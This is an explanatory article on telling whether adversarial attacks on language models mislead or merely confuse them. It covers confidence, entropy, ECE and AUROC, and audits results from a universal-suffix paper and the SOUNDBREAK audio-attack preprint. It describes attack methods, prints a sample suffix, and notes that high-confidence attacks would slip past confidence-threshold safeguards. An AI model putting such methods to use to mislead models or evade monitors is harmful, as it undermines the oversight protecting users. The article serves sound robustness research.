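# How to tell whether adversarial attacks on language models induce misbehaviour or mere uncertainty

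## What is the difference between an attack that misleads a model and one that confuses it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, often the most probable, and adds it to the text. These probabilities give a rough measure of how settled the model is on an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used questions with four numbered options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and recorded how much probability each model gave to the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 just after the word "Answer:". A model that puts nearly all of its probability on one digit has a clear favourite, while one that spreads it evenly over the four is guessing.

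An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to an input, designed to make a model fail. Researchers compare the attacked input with the clean input, which is the same task without the attack. Such attacks predate chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent self-driving cars into the oncoming lane.

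Some attackers of language models swap in synonyms or typos that leave the meaning intact for a human reader. Others append a suffix, a string of words or symbols that a search procedure has found to disrupt the model's behaviour. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, built both kinds of attack, and a single string of their trigger words could be reused on any number of prompts. If a model also accepts sound or images, an attacker can leave the text alone and add computed noise to a recording or picture, as Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did in *SOUNDBREAK* with the audio of video clips. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page or a file. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

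These labels overlap because some describe a technique and others a purpose. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, notes that the same suffix-generating method can produce a jailbreak or a prompt injection. It uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside data, whereas Vassilev and colleagues also include a direct kind, which the user types in. An attack's purpose affects how its success is measured. An attack on question answering succeeds when a right answer turns wrong, but a jailbreak has no right answer to change, so it succeeds when the model gives a harmful reply.

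### One question, two attacks

Suppose a model is asked which city the Prado museum is in, and it can choose between Madrid, Milan, Rome and Vienna. Two attacks each make it fail. The question and the probabilities are invented.

| Input | Madrid (correct) | Milan | Rome | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First attack | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second attack | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

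The first attack misled the model and the second confused it, but an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them because the model picks Milan both times. After the first attack, Milan has a probability of about 85%, while Madrid has about 5% and no other city has more. After the second, Milan has about 32% and Madrid about 28%, so a slight change of wording might reverse their order. If the program drew its answers at random in proportion to these probabilities, it would still usually answer Milan after the first attack, but after the second it would answer Madrid almost as often as Milan.

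Output confidence is easily confused with support for the correct answer. Output confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it produces, which is 0.93 on the clean input, 0.85 after the first attack and 0.32 after the second. Support for the correct answer is the probability the model gives to Madrid, whichever city it produces. This falls from 0.93 to 0.05 under the first attack and to 0.28 under the second. The first attack leaves the model nearly as confident as before, but in a wrong answer, so the larger fall in support for Madrid does not show that this attack made the model more uncertain than the second did.

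Researchers who contrast misbehaviour with uncertainty use "misbehaviour" for the first pattern, in which the model systematically produces a wrong or harmful output, and not because it is uncertain between options. Many real cases will fall between the two patterns, such as when a model gives Milan a probability of 0.55 and Madrid 0.35. A study that averages over thousands of questions may well mix both patterns in one figure.

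### What researchers mean by misalignment

Some researchers attribute confident wrong answers to misalignment. Hussain and colleagues, for example, whose model stayed confident under attack, attribute its failures to "internal misalignment". But "misalignment" has at least three largely unrelated meanings in this literature.

In work on models that process several kinds of input, alignment means agreement between the parts that handle them, and does not concern the model's goals. One component turns sound into numbers, another does the same for pictures, and the rest of the network combines the results. An attack on the sound can spoil the combination even when the picture is intact. Researchers also call inputs misaligned when their content conflicts. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a test with videos whose picture and soundtrack did not match. The accuracy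 of two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2, fell by roughly 15 to 25%, both on questions about the picture and on questions about the sound. Two others, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, stayed accurate on the picture but fell to between 1 and 4% on the sound, apparently because they relied almost entirely on vision.

In AI safety, by contrast, misalignment is about goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the system must knowingly cause harm against its developers' intent. "Knowingly" is broad here and covers any reason for the harm that lies in the system or its training. Under this definition,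 a chatbot that jokes about death without being told that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake but is not misaligned. An adversarial attack is harder to classify because the attacker supplies the input, but the weakness it exploits is in the model.

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) lists uncertainty and a mismatch between a model's safety training and the conditions of its deployment as two weaknesses that attacks exploit. On this account, an attack may well exploit both, so evidence of one would not rule out the other.

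Researchers who study confidence use "alignment" to mean agreement between the confidence a model states when asked, in words or as a percentage, and the confidence calculated from its token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires both to refer to the same answer to the same question, and that answer must be the model's own, not the one in the answer key. If a model writes that it is 95% sure and its token probabilities come to 0.60, the two numbers are misaligned, regardless of the model's values. Such disagreement is common. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only weak agreement on individual questions across 10 tasks and 30 models.

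A model can be confidently wrong without a conflict of goals or an attacker. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more. The instruction-tuned versions gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. The paper attributes most of the increase to the further training, which widens the lead of the top candidate answer even when that answer is wrong. The errors concerned matters such as the facts of a little-known person's life, and nothing about them suggests a purpose. Likewise, the 0.85 for Milan in the museum example could come from a fault in how the model combines its inputs, from ordinary overconfidence or from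 something worse, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. It is epistemic when the question is clear but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. It is aleatoric when it comes from variability in the task itself, which in language usually means an ambiguous input. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which no amount of sporting knowledge can settle until somebody names the sport. An ambiguous question calls for a request to clarify or no answer, while missing knowledge calls for hedging, looking up the answer or using a better model.

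Both ignorance and ambiguity can flatten the probabilities. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model that does not know the answer tends to spread its probability evenly over the options. A model that does know may still produce several different answers because the question permits them. An attack could cause either state. Suppose the second attack on the museum question was a typing error, "Prad museum". The model might then hesitate between the Prado in Madrid and the Fondazione Prada, an art institution in Milan. This ambiguity would explain the near tie between the two cities, but hardly the 0.40 that Rome and Vienna share. If computed noise wiped out the key word instead, the model would have no basis for choosing and would naturally spread its probability evenly over all four cities.

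It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it is uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge. Nahum and colleagues point out that "What is the tallest building in the world?" has several readings (highest occupied floor, highest tip) which may all lead to the same building, so the answer shows no sign of the ambiguity. A model that lacks knowledge can also hide ambiguity by repeating one guess for every reading. The method Nahum and colleagues propose instead has a model write possible clarifications of the question, groups those that mean the same and measures how widely the groups spread. On three benchmarks it picked out ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for the answer-based approach. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random ambiguous input above a random unambiguous one, and guessing gives 0.5, so neither result is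 strong. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split between ambiguity and missing knowledge too crude for language models, because it obscures whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the input or from a poor internal representation of it, a distinction that often matters for attacked inputs.

### Why the distinction matters

One of the simplest safeguards for a language model is a confidence threshold. The system passes on an answer if its output confidence exceeds the threshold, and otherwise withholds it or refers the question to a person. A threshold of 0.60 would stop the second attack on the museum question, which produces an answer with a confidence of 0.32, but not the first, which produces one with a confidence of 0.85. A threshold of 0.90 would stop both, but would also hold back every correct answer with a confidence below 0.90.

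A model can do some of this withholding itself. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models the fifth option of not answering, and found that low confidence, measured beforehand, was by far the best predictor of which models would abstain and when. They then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising the confidence signal made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal made it abstain more often. The experiment involved no attacks, but it suggests that an attack which keeps confidence high would defeat both this safeguard and the threshold. Not every model abstains readily. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, did so on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

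In Huang and colleagues' data, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B answered 9,258 questions correctly, but a strict threshold of 0.95 would have withheld 5,125 of those answers. Of the 5,499 answers above the threshold, 1,366 were wrong, or about one in four. For the base version of the same model, about one in 25 answers above the threshold was wrong.

Asking again does not help much with errors of this kind. When the researchers drew ten fresh answers for each confident error of the instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of the errors were rigid, meaning the same false name came back. Semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning, distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. The researchers also tried five remedies that do not change the model's weights, including cautionary prompts and a round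 of self-correction. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Changing the training method to limit the top candidate's lead over the others cut confident errors by up to 35%.

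## How are confidence, the confidence gap and the accuracy drop measured?

To compare a model's behaviour on clean and attacked inputs, researchers convert its token probabilities into one number per answer and average those numbers over many questions. Both steps can be done in more than one way, and the same data can show a large fall in confidence with one method and almost none with another.

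### Confidence in a single choice

For multiple-choice questions the simplest measure is the maximum option probability, the largest probability the model gives to any of the k options:

maximum option probability = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

In the museum example this is the same as output confidence. The probabilities there add up to one over the four cities, but a real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert one to the other by discarding every token that is not an option, then dividing each option's probability by the total for all options. Suppose that after the second attack the model gave 0.16 to Milan, 0.14 to Madrid and 0.10 each to Rome and Vienna. Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives the 0.32, 0.28, 0.20 and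 0.20 of the example. The confidence in Milan is 0.16 before the division and 0.32 after it, but the second figure does not show that half the probability went to tokens outside the list.

Some of that half may be on synonyms for the options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, with the options "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Any probability the model puts on "bathtub" counts for neither option. The paper shows that such synonyms cannot change the winner as long as the total probability outside the options is smaller than the leader's margin over the runner-up. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the margin is 0.20 and only 0.10 is left over, so "whirlpool bath" would win even if all of the remainder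 belonged to "puddle". In the museum case the margin is 0.02 and 0.50 is left over, so synonyms could change the winner.

### Confidence in a longer answer

A written answer has one probability per token. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks with every token added, so researchers usually average the logarithms over the n tokens and convert the result back:

sequence confidence = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

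This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and Hussain and colleagues use it for their audio attacks. Perplexity is its reciprocal:

perplexity = 1 / sequence confidence

A sequence confidence of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens at each step.

An average over many tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about one word. Suppose a model under attack answers the museum question in a sentence of twenty tokens. Nineteen of them (grammar, the museum's name, words copied from the question) have probability 0.99, and the city has 0.05. The logarithms add up to 19 × (−0.010) − 2.996 = −3.187, and their mean is −0.159, so the sequence confidence is 0.85 and the perplexity 1.17. If the program always picks the most probable token, a probability of 0.05 means that the model spread its probability over at least twenty tokens when choosing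 the word that answers the question. If all twenty tokens of the clean reply had probability 0.99, the attack would lower sequence confidence by 0.14 and confidence in the city by 0.94.

Sequence confidence also depends on the length of the reply. The same doubtful city in a five-token reply gives a sequence confidence of 0.54, so an attack that makes a model wordier can raise the score without raising its confidence in the answer. Dividing by length does not always help. *TokUR* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that dividing by length lowered the AUROC of two scores for detecting wrong solutions. It also found that length alone was a competitive detector when shorter solutions were counted as more confident.

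Other ways of combining the token probabilities also have faults. The ordinary mean of the twenty probabilities is 0.94, which hides the doubtful city even more, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this mean can be overconfident. The minimum, 0.05, exposes the doubtful city. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applies such measures to computer code written by models, includes the minimum because one low-confidence token may signal an unreliable output. But a low probability may equally reflect a harmless choice of wording, such as "lies" instead of "is". *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that a single unusual word can also lower the geometric mean of an otherwise confident reply. Some researchers weight tokens by their relevance to the answer, which helps only if the weights pick out the right word.

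### How widely the probability spreads

Entropy takes in all the options and not just the leader:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

With natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to log k for k options, which is 1.39 for four. In the museum example, it is 0.33 on the clean input, 0.59 after the first attack and 1.36 after the second, close to the maximum. Entropy can also differ between cases with the same maximum option probability. For example, it is 0.69 when a model gives two cities 0.50 each, but 1.24 when it gives one city 0.50 and divides the rest evenly among the other three.

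Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so researchers estimate entropy for free text from a sample of answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this measure. Predictive entropy averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and counts "John is my brother" and "My brother is John" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. Suppose ten samples contain "Milan" four times, "It is in Milan" three times and "Madrid" three times. Using these frequencies as probabilities, the entropy is 1.09 over the three wordings but 0.61 over the two meanings.

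### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

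Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A rise in ECE under attack often repeats the evidence of confident error already given by the accuracy drop and the confidence gap. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the rise in ECE equals the accuracy drop minus the confidence gap. For instance, if mean confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.85 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.72, ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.13. This rise of 0.10 is the accuracy drop of 0.18 minus the confidence gap of 0.08.

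The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues also use, penalises confident errors on each question. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The first attack on the museum question worsened this score more than the second did, even though it raised entropy less.

| Measure | Clean | First attack | Second attack |
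|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum option probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.70 |

AUROC ignores the level of confidence and looks only at the ranking. To find out how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a researcher compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs

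If three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and two wrong ones have 0.85 and 0.40, the right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. An attack that lowered every confidence by 0.20 would leave the AUROC unchanged. The same formula can also measure how well confidence separates clean inputs from attacked ones, but a good result there doesn't guarantee a good result at separating right answers from wrong ones, or vice versa.

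Both ECE and AUROC depend on answers being marked correctly. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a share p of the right/wrong labels flips at random, the AUROC becomes AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, so an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 when one label in ten is flipped. Systematic marking errors do more harm because they can favour one uncertainty measure over another. Perplexity was among the three best measures on 12.5% of the datasets when judged by an average over several language-model graders, but on 44% when the researchers picked whichever marking method suited perplexity best.

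### Support for the correct answer

Support for the correct answer differs from output confidence only when the model answers wrongly, but the difference can then be large. If an attack on a yes/no question lowers support for the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.10, output confidence is still 0.90, because the model now assigns 0.90 to the wrong answer.

Support and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.40 and the two wrong options have 0.35 and 0.25. If an attack changes these to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, support rises but the answer becomes wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to predict the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. Knowing how much probability the correct choice would gain was not enough, because accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability shifts among the wrong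 choices.

### Which answers go into the confidence gap

The confidence gap is a difference between two means:

confidence gap = mean output confidence on clean inputs − mean output confidence on attacked inputs

A positive gap means the attack lowered confidence. The size of the gap depends heavily on which questions the researcher includes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.90 each, and an attack makes 20 of the answers wrong, lowers their confidence to 0.50, and leaves the other 80 unchanged. The gap is 0.08 over all 100 questions but 0.40 over the 20 successful attacks. Hussain and colleagues average over successful attacks only, which is the better choice for studying the failures themselves, but their gaps can't be compared with those from a study that averages over all questions.

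### From attack success rate to accuracy drop

The attack success rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack:

attack success rate = (right answers that the attack turns wrong) / (right answers on clean inputs)

The accuracy drop also reflects changes in the other direction, since an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer right by accident. Let c be the clean accuracy, s the attack success rate and r the share of originally wrong answers that become right. The attack removes sc from the accuracy and adds r(1 − c), so

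accuracy drop = sc − r(1 − c)

Most studies do not report r, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the accuracy drop lies between sc − (1 − c) and sc. With a clean accuracy of 0.90 and a success rate of 0.20, the drop is between 0.08 and 0.18. The width of this range is the clean error rate, 1 − c, so the two measures are almost interchangeable for a model that is nearly always right, but not for a weak one. With c = 0.50 and s = 0.40, the range is −0.30 to 0.20, so accuracy might even improve under an attack that makes 40% of the correct answers wrong.

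When a study reports only the drop d, the same equation limits the success rate to between d/c and (d + 1 − c)/c. The rate must also lie between 0 and 1.

### Correcting for a preference for certain labels

A model may favour one label regardless of the question. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found such preferences in 12 open-weight models. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the labels 0, 1 and 2 were correct equally often, but the models generally favoured 1, and Llama3.1-8B never answered 2.

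*Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, by Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), corrects for this by subtracting the score that a label gets with no question. The researchers first record the log-probability of the label after the question, the suffix and the words "The answer is:". They then record it after "The answer is:" alone, and subtract:

corrected support = log P(label, with question and suffix) − log P(label, with neither)

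Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20 without a question, and 0.66 and 0.30 with one. The model still answers "yes". But the question multiplied the probability of "yes" by 1.1 and that of "no" by 1.5. The corrected scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 0.10 and 0.41, so "no" now scores higher. Researchers call such scores "calibrated", a sense of the word unrelated to ECE.

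The idea goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which estimated the bias with content-free inputs such as "N/A". On the base version of Llama3.1-8B, Bhatt and Ivanova found that this correction raised accuracy by about 7 to 12 points on four sets of yes/no questions but lowered it by about 10 to 14 points on four sets of four-choice questions. Their own correction, which they estimate from sample questions, kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one in ten cases when they reused it on another model or prompt format. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that in tasks that compare two texts, using "N/A" for both makes them match, which can bias the model towards the label for a match. The bare "The answer is:" avoids this problem, but it may not be neutral either.

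The correction does not alter the measured change in support under attack, because the no-question input contains no suffix. Its score is therefore the same before and after the attack and cancels out. If the suffix creates a preference for "no" whatever the question, the correction does not remove it. Detecting that preference would require a comparison input with the suffix but without the question.

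### Two results from universal suffixes

A universal suffix is one fixed string that lowers accuracy on many different inputs. Soor and colleagues give the example "dash OleDb dangling haste". A companion paper, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), tests suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens on three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama) with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The five tasks cover sentiment, inference between sentences, paraphrase (MRPC), yes/no questions (BoolQ) and physical common sense. Each suffix is developed on one model and then tested on all three.

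The paper reports accuracy and calibrated cross-entropy, which for a label with one spelling is corrected support with the sign reversed. It says low values indicate weak support for the correct label, but under its formula calibrated cross-entropy rises as support falls. Accuracy comes from the uncorrected scores. Two results with four-token suffixes show how far the measures can diverge.

| Task | Suffix trained on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Change in calibrated cross-entropy |
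|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Phi-1.5 | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.70 | +1.94 |
| MRPC | Qwen2-1.5B | Phi-1.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 | −0.22 |

On BoolQ, a rise of 1.94 means that the probability of the correct label fell by a factor of about seven (e to the power 1.94), in the geometric mean over questions. Accuracy can stay the same if the probability of the wrong label falls by the same factor. Suppose "yes" goes from 0.70 to 0.10 and "no" from 0.10 to 0.014, with the rest going to other tokens. "Yes" is still the more likely label, and its share of the two labels' probability is still 0.88. The fall may also be mainly on questions that Qwen2 already got wrong, which would not lower accuracy. Or the suffix may have changed answers in both directions. By the limits above, with a clean accuracy of 0.70 and no drop, it could have made up to 43% of the correct answers wrong while correcting an equal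 number of wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that the suffix tilts the boundary between the labels without often flipping the answer. That is possible, but calibrated cross-entropy does not measure the distance between the labels. The effect is also unstable, since a ten-token suffix trained on the same model lowered calibrated cross-entropy by 0.79 and accuracy by 6 points.

On MRPC, the accuracy of Phi-1.5 fell by 46 points, yet support for the correct label rose by a factor of about 1.25. This can happen if the suffix moves probability from the rest of the vocabulary to both labels, but more to the wrong one. For example, if the correct label goes from 0.30 to 0.37 and the wrong one from 0.20 to 0.55, the answer flips even though the correct label has gained probability. Output confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.55 over the whole vocabulary, but stays at 0.60 if the two labels are rescaled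 to add up to one. Rescaling also reverses the change in support for the correct label, which then falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

The size of the MRPC drop suggests that Phi-1.5 may have switched from giving almost every sentence pair one label to giving almost every pair the other. Soor and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 0.453 at all three suffix lengths, from a clean accuracy of 0.73. If a model made this switch on every pair, its accuracy would fall from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. Counting the labels Phi-1.5 chose would show whether it switched this way.

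The reinforcement-learning paper generally finds lower accuracy with higher calibrated cross-entropy, and interprets this as a sign that the suffixes push the evidence in the intended direction rather than merely adding random noise. The metric cannot support that conclusion, because noise that flattens the probabilities also reduces support for the correct label. In the museum example, cross-entropy for Madrid rises by 2.92 under the attack that misled the model and by 1.20 under the one that confused it. An increase alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two attacks; that requires output confidence or entropy.

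## Where does the claim come from that steady confidence reveals internal misalignment?

The claim comes from *SOUNDBREAK*, a preprint that five researchers at Virginia Tech posted on 20 January 2026. Hussain and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a model answer questions about a video wrongly by altering only the video's sound. Their strongest attack turned 96% of the model's correct answers wrong, while mean confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. They attributed the errors to what they called internal misalignment rather than to uncertainty.

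### One sound for every video

Hussain and colleagues ran most of their tests on VideoLLaMA2, a model that takes video, sound and text. Its audio and visual encoders turn the sound and pictures into embeddings (lists of numbers), which a 28-layer language model processes together with the question. The researchers also used Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, which have a different type of audio encoder.

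The attack adds a ten-second sound to the soundtrack, repeating it if the video is longer, and leaves the pictures and the question unchanged. The researchers started with a recording of ringing bells and used a program to adjust it over many training questions, which produced a single sound for all videos. Making such a sound requires full access to the model's internals. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer.

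The experiments used three benchmarks. AVQA has multiple-choice questions about real scenes with natural sounds, and many of the questions require both the sound and the picture. Music-AVQA has short-answer questions about musical performances. AVSD has videos of people doing everyday things at home. The model describes each video, and another language model judges whether the description is correct. An attack on AVSD succeeds when the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

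The sound has seven versions. Several act on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. The table gives the attack success rates on VideoLLaMA2, in percent, for sounds trained on AVQA.

| Attack | What it disturbs | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Lowers support for the correct answer | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 |
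| Audio encoder | Pushes the embeddings of the sound away from their clean values | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 |
| Vision attention | Reduces attention to the pictures | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 |
| Audio attention | Increases attention to the attacked sound | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 |
| Attention randomisation | Pushes the attention weights towards a random pattern | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 |
| Hidden states | Pushes the numbers computed in every layer away from their clean values | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 |
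| Combined | Pursues all six aims with equal weight | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 |

The low rates on Music-AVQA are mostly due to the choice of training benchmark. When the researchers trained the audio-encoder attack on Music-AVQA instead, it succeeded on 89.07% of that benchmark's questions but only 2.30% of AVQA's. The sounds also hardly transfer between models. The answer-likelihood sound made for VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 4.61% of the time on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. Even sounds trained on those two models with the same aim reached only 5.10% and 4.40%.

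On AVSD, all seven attacks succeed about half the time, including those that do little on AVQA. A free description can go wrong in more ways than a choice among options. The study also doesn't compare the attacks with ordinary noise, so we can't tell how many of the verdicts such noise would have changed too.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on how long the training ran and how many questions it used. The answer-likelihood attack reached 93.15% on AVQA after longer training on more questions, compared with 10.27% in the table. The audio-encoder attack reached 73.51% in a separate run with the loosest limit on loudness, compared with 89.12% in the table. Hussain and colleagues note that success rates are sensitive to the random starting conditions, so the table is best read as a comparison of seven training runs rather than of the most each method can achieve.

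Hussain and colleagues write in their abstract that attacks can succeed with little audible distortion. That describes the audio-attention attack fairly well, but the combined attack distorted the recording heavily. The part of the recording that did not match the original had about four times the energy of the part that did.

### What the researchers concluded

On AVQA the combined attack cut VideoLLaMA2's accuracy from 0.956 to 0.039, well below random guessing. On the questions where the attack succeeded, mean sequence confidence was 0.93 for clean inputs and 0.85 for attacked ones, a confidence gap of 0.08. Hussain and colleagues also report that several other attacks have small or negative gaps, and conclude that "adversarial failures arise from internal misalignment rather than uncertainty".

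The preprint does not define "internal misalignment". Elsewhere it mostly uses "alignment" for agreement between sound, vision and language, and it recommends defences that check whether these inputs are consistent. The phrase probably means that the attacked model combines its inputs wrongly. Nothing in the preprint suggests a conflict of goals.

They also conclude that, because the model gives wrong answers with nearly the same confidence as right ones, such failures are "difficult to detect through output uncertainty monitoring". The researchers did not build such a monitor, and they report only mean confidence, not how far the values for clean and attacked inputs overlap. Means of 0.93 and 0.85 could come from distributions that overlap almost completely or very little.

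### Confidence under each attack

The preprint gives mean sequence confidence for all seven attacks on each benchmark. The figures appear to come from VideoLLaMA2, the only model on which the researchers say they trained all seven attacks. The AVQA and AVSD results follow.

| Attack | AVQA clean | AVQA attacked | AVQA gap | AVSD clean | AVSD attacked | AVSD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.060 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.010 |
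| Audio encoder | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.130 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.010 |
| Vision attention | 0.935 | 0.838 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.660 | −0.010 |
| Audio attention | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.223 | 0.650 | 0.660 | −0.010 |
| Attention randomisation | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.085 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.000 |
| Hidden states | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.108 | 0.640 | 0.650 | −0.010 |
| Combined | 0.930 | 0.850 | 0.080 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.008 |

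On AVQA, every attack lowered confidence, by between 0.060 and 0.223. The average drop across the seven attacks was 0.11, and the combined attack, which the researchers use as their example, caused the second-smallest. The audio-attention attack caused by far the largest drop, although it turned more than half of the correct answers wrong. A high success rate therefore does not consistently go with a small drop in confidence.

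Each row's mean covers only the questions that its attack made the model answer wrongly, so clean confidence differs from row to row and the seven gaps compare different sets of questions. If these are the same 2,000 AVQA questions used to calculate the success rates, the mean covers about 1,840 questions for the combined attack and about 200 for the answer-likelihood attack. The answer-likelihood and randomisation attacks seem to have succeeded mainly on questions where the model was already less confident, with mean clean confidence of 0.816 and 0.798. The vision-attention and hidden-state attacks had similarly low success rates, but mean clean confidence was about 0.93 on the questions where they succeeded.

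The negative gaps that Hussain and colleagues mention appear only on AVSD, where three attacks have a gap of −0.010. Most of the AVSD figures seem to be rounded to two decimal places. If so, the true gaps could be anywhere from almost zero to −0.020. Confidence on AVSD hardly changed under any attack, but it was only about 0.65 to begin with.

The Music-AVQA figures are harder to interpret because the column headings conflict with the printed differences. According to the headings, the combined attack raised confidence from 0.750 to 0.855, and the other six attacks also raised it. The preprint defines the difference as clean minus attacked confidence, so all seven differences should be negative, but it lists positive values from 0.033 to 0.105.

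Swapped headings are the more likely explanation. The attacked figure comes before the clean one for AVQA and AVSD, and if Music-AVQA follows the same order, the printed difference is correct in every row. In that case, the combined attack lowered confidence on Music-AVQA from 0.855 to 0.750, a larger fall than on AVQA. If instead the headings are right and the signs are wrong, the attacks would have made the model more confident on Music-AVQA, a more striking result than any the researchers claim.

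### Accuracy drops that do not fit the success rates

Comparing the success rates with the accuracy figures reveals a second problem. Clean accuracy on AVQA is 0.956, so each success rate limits the accuracy drop to a range only 0.044 wide.

| Attack | Drop implied by the success rate | Printed drop |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.054 to 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Audio encoder | 0.808 to 0.852 | 0.846 |
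| Vision attention | 0.135 to 0.179 | 0.036 |
| Audio attention | 0.493 to 0.537 | 0.546 |
| Attention randomisation | 0.121 to 0.165 | 0.046 |
| Hidden states | 0.101 to 0.145 | 0.161 |
| Combined | 0.874 to 0.918 | 0.918 |

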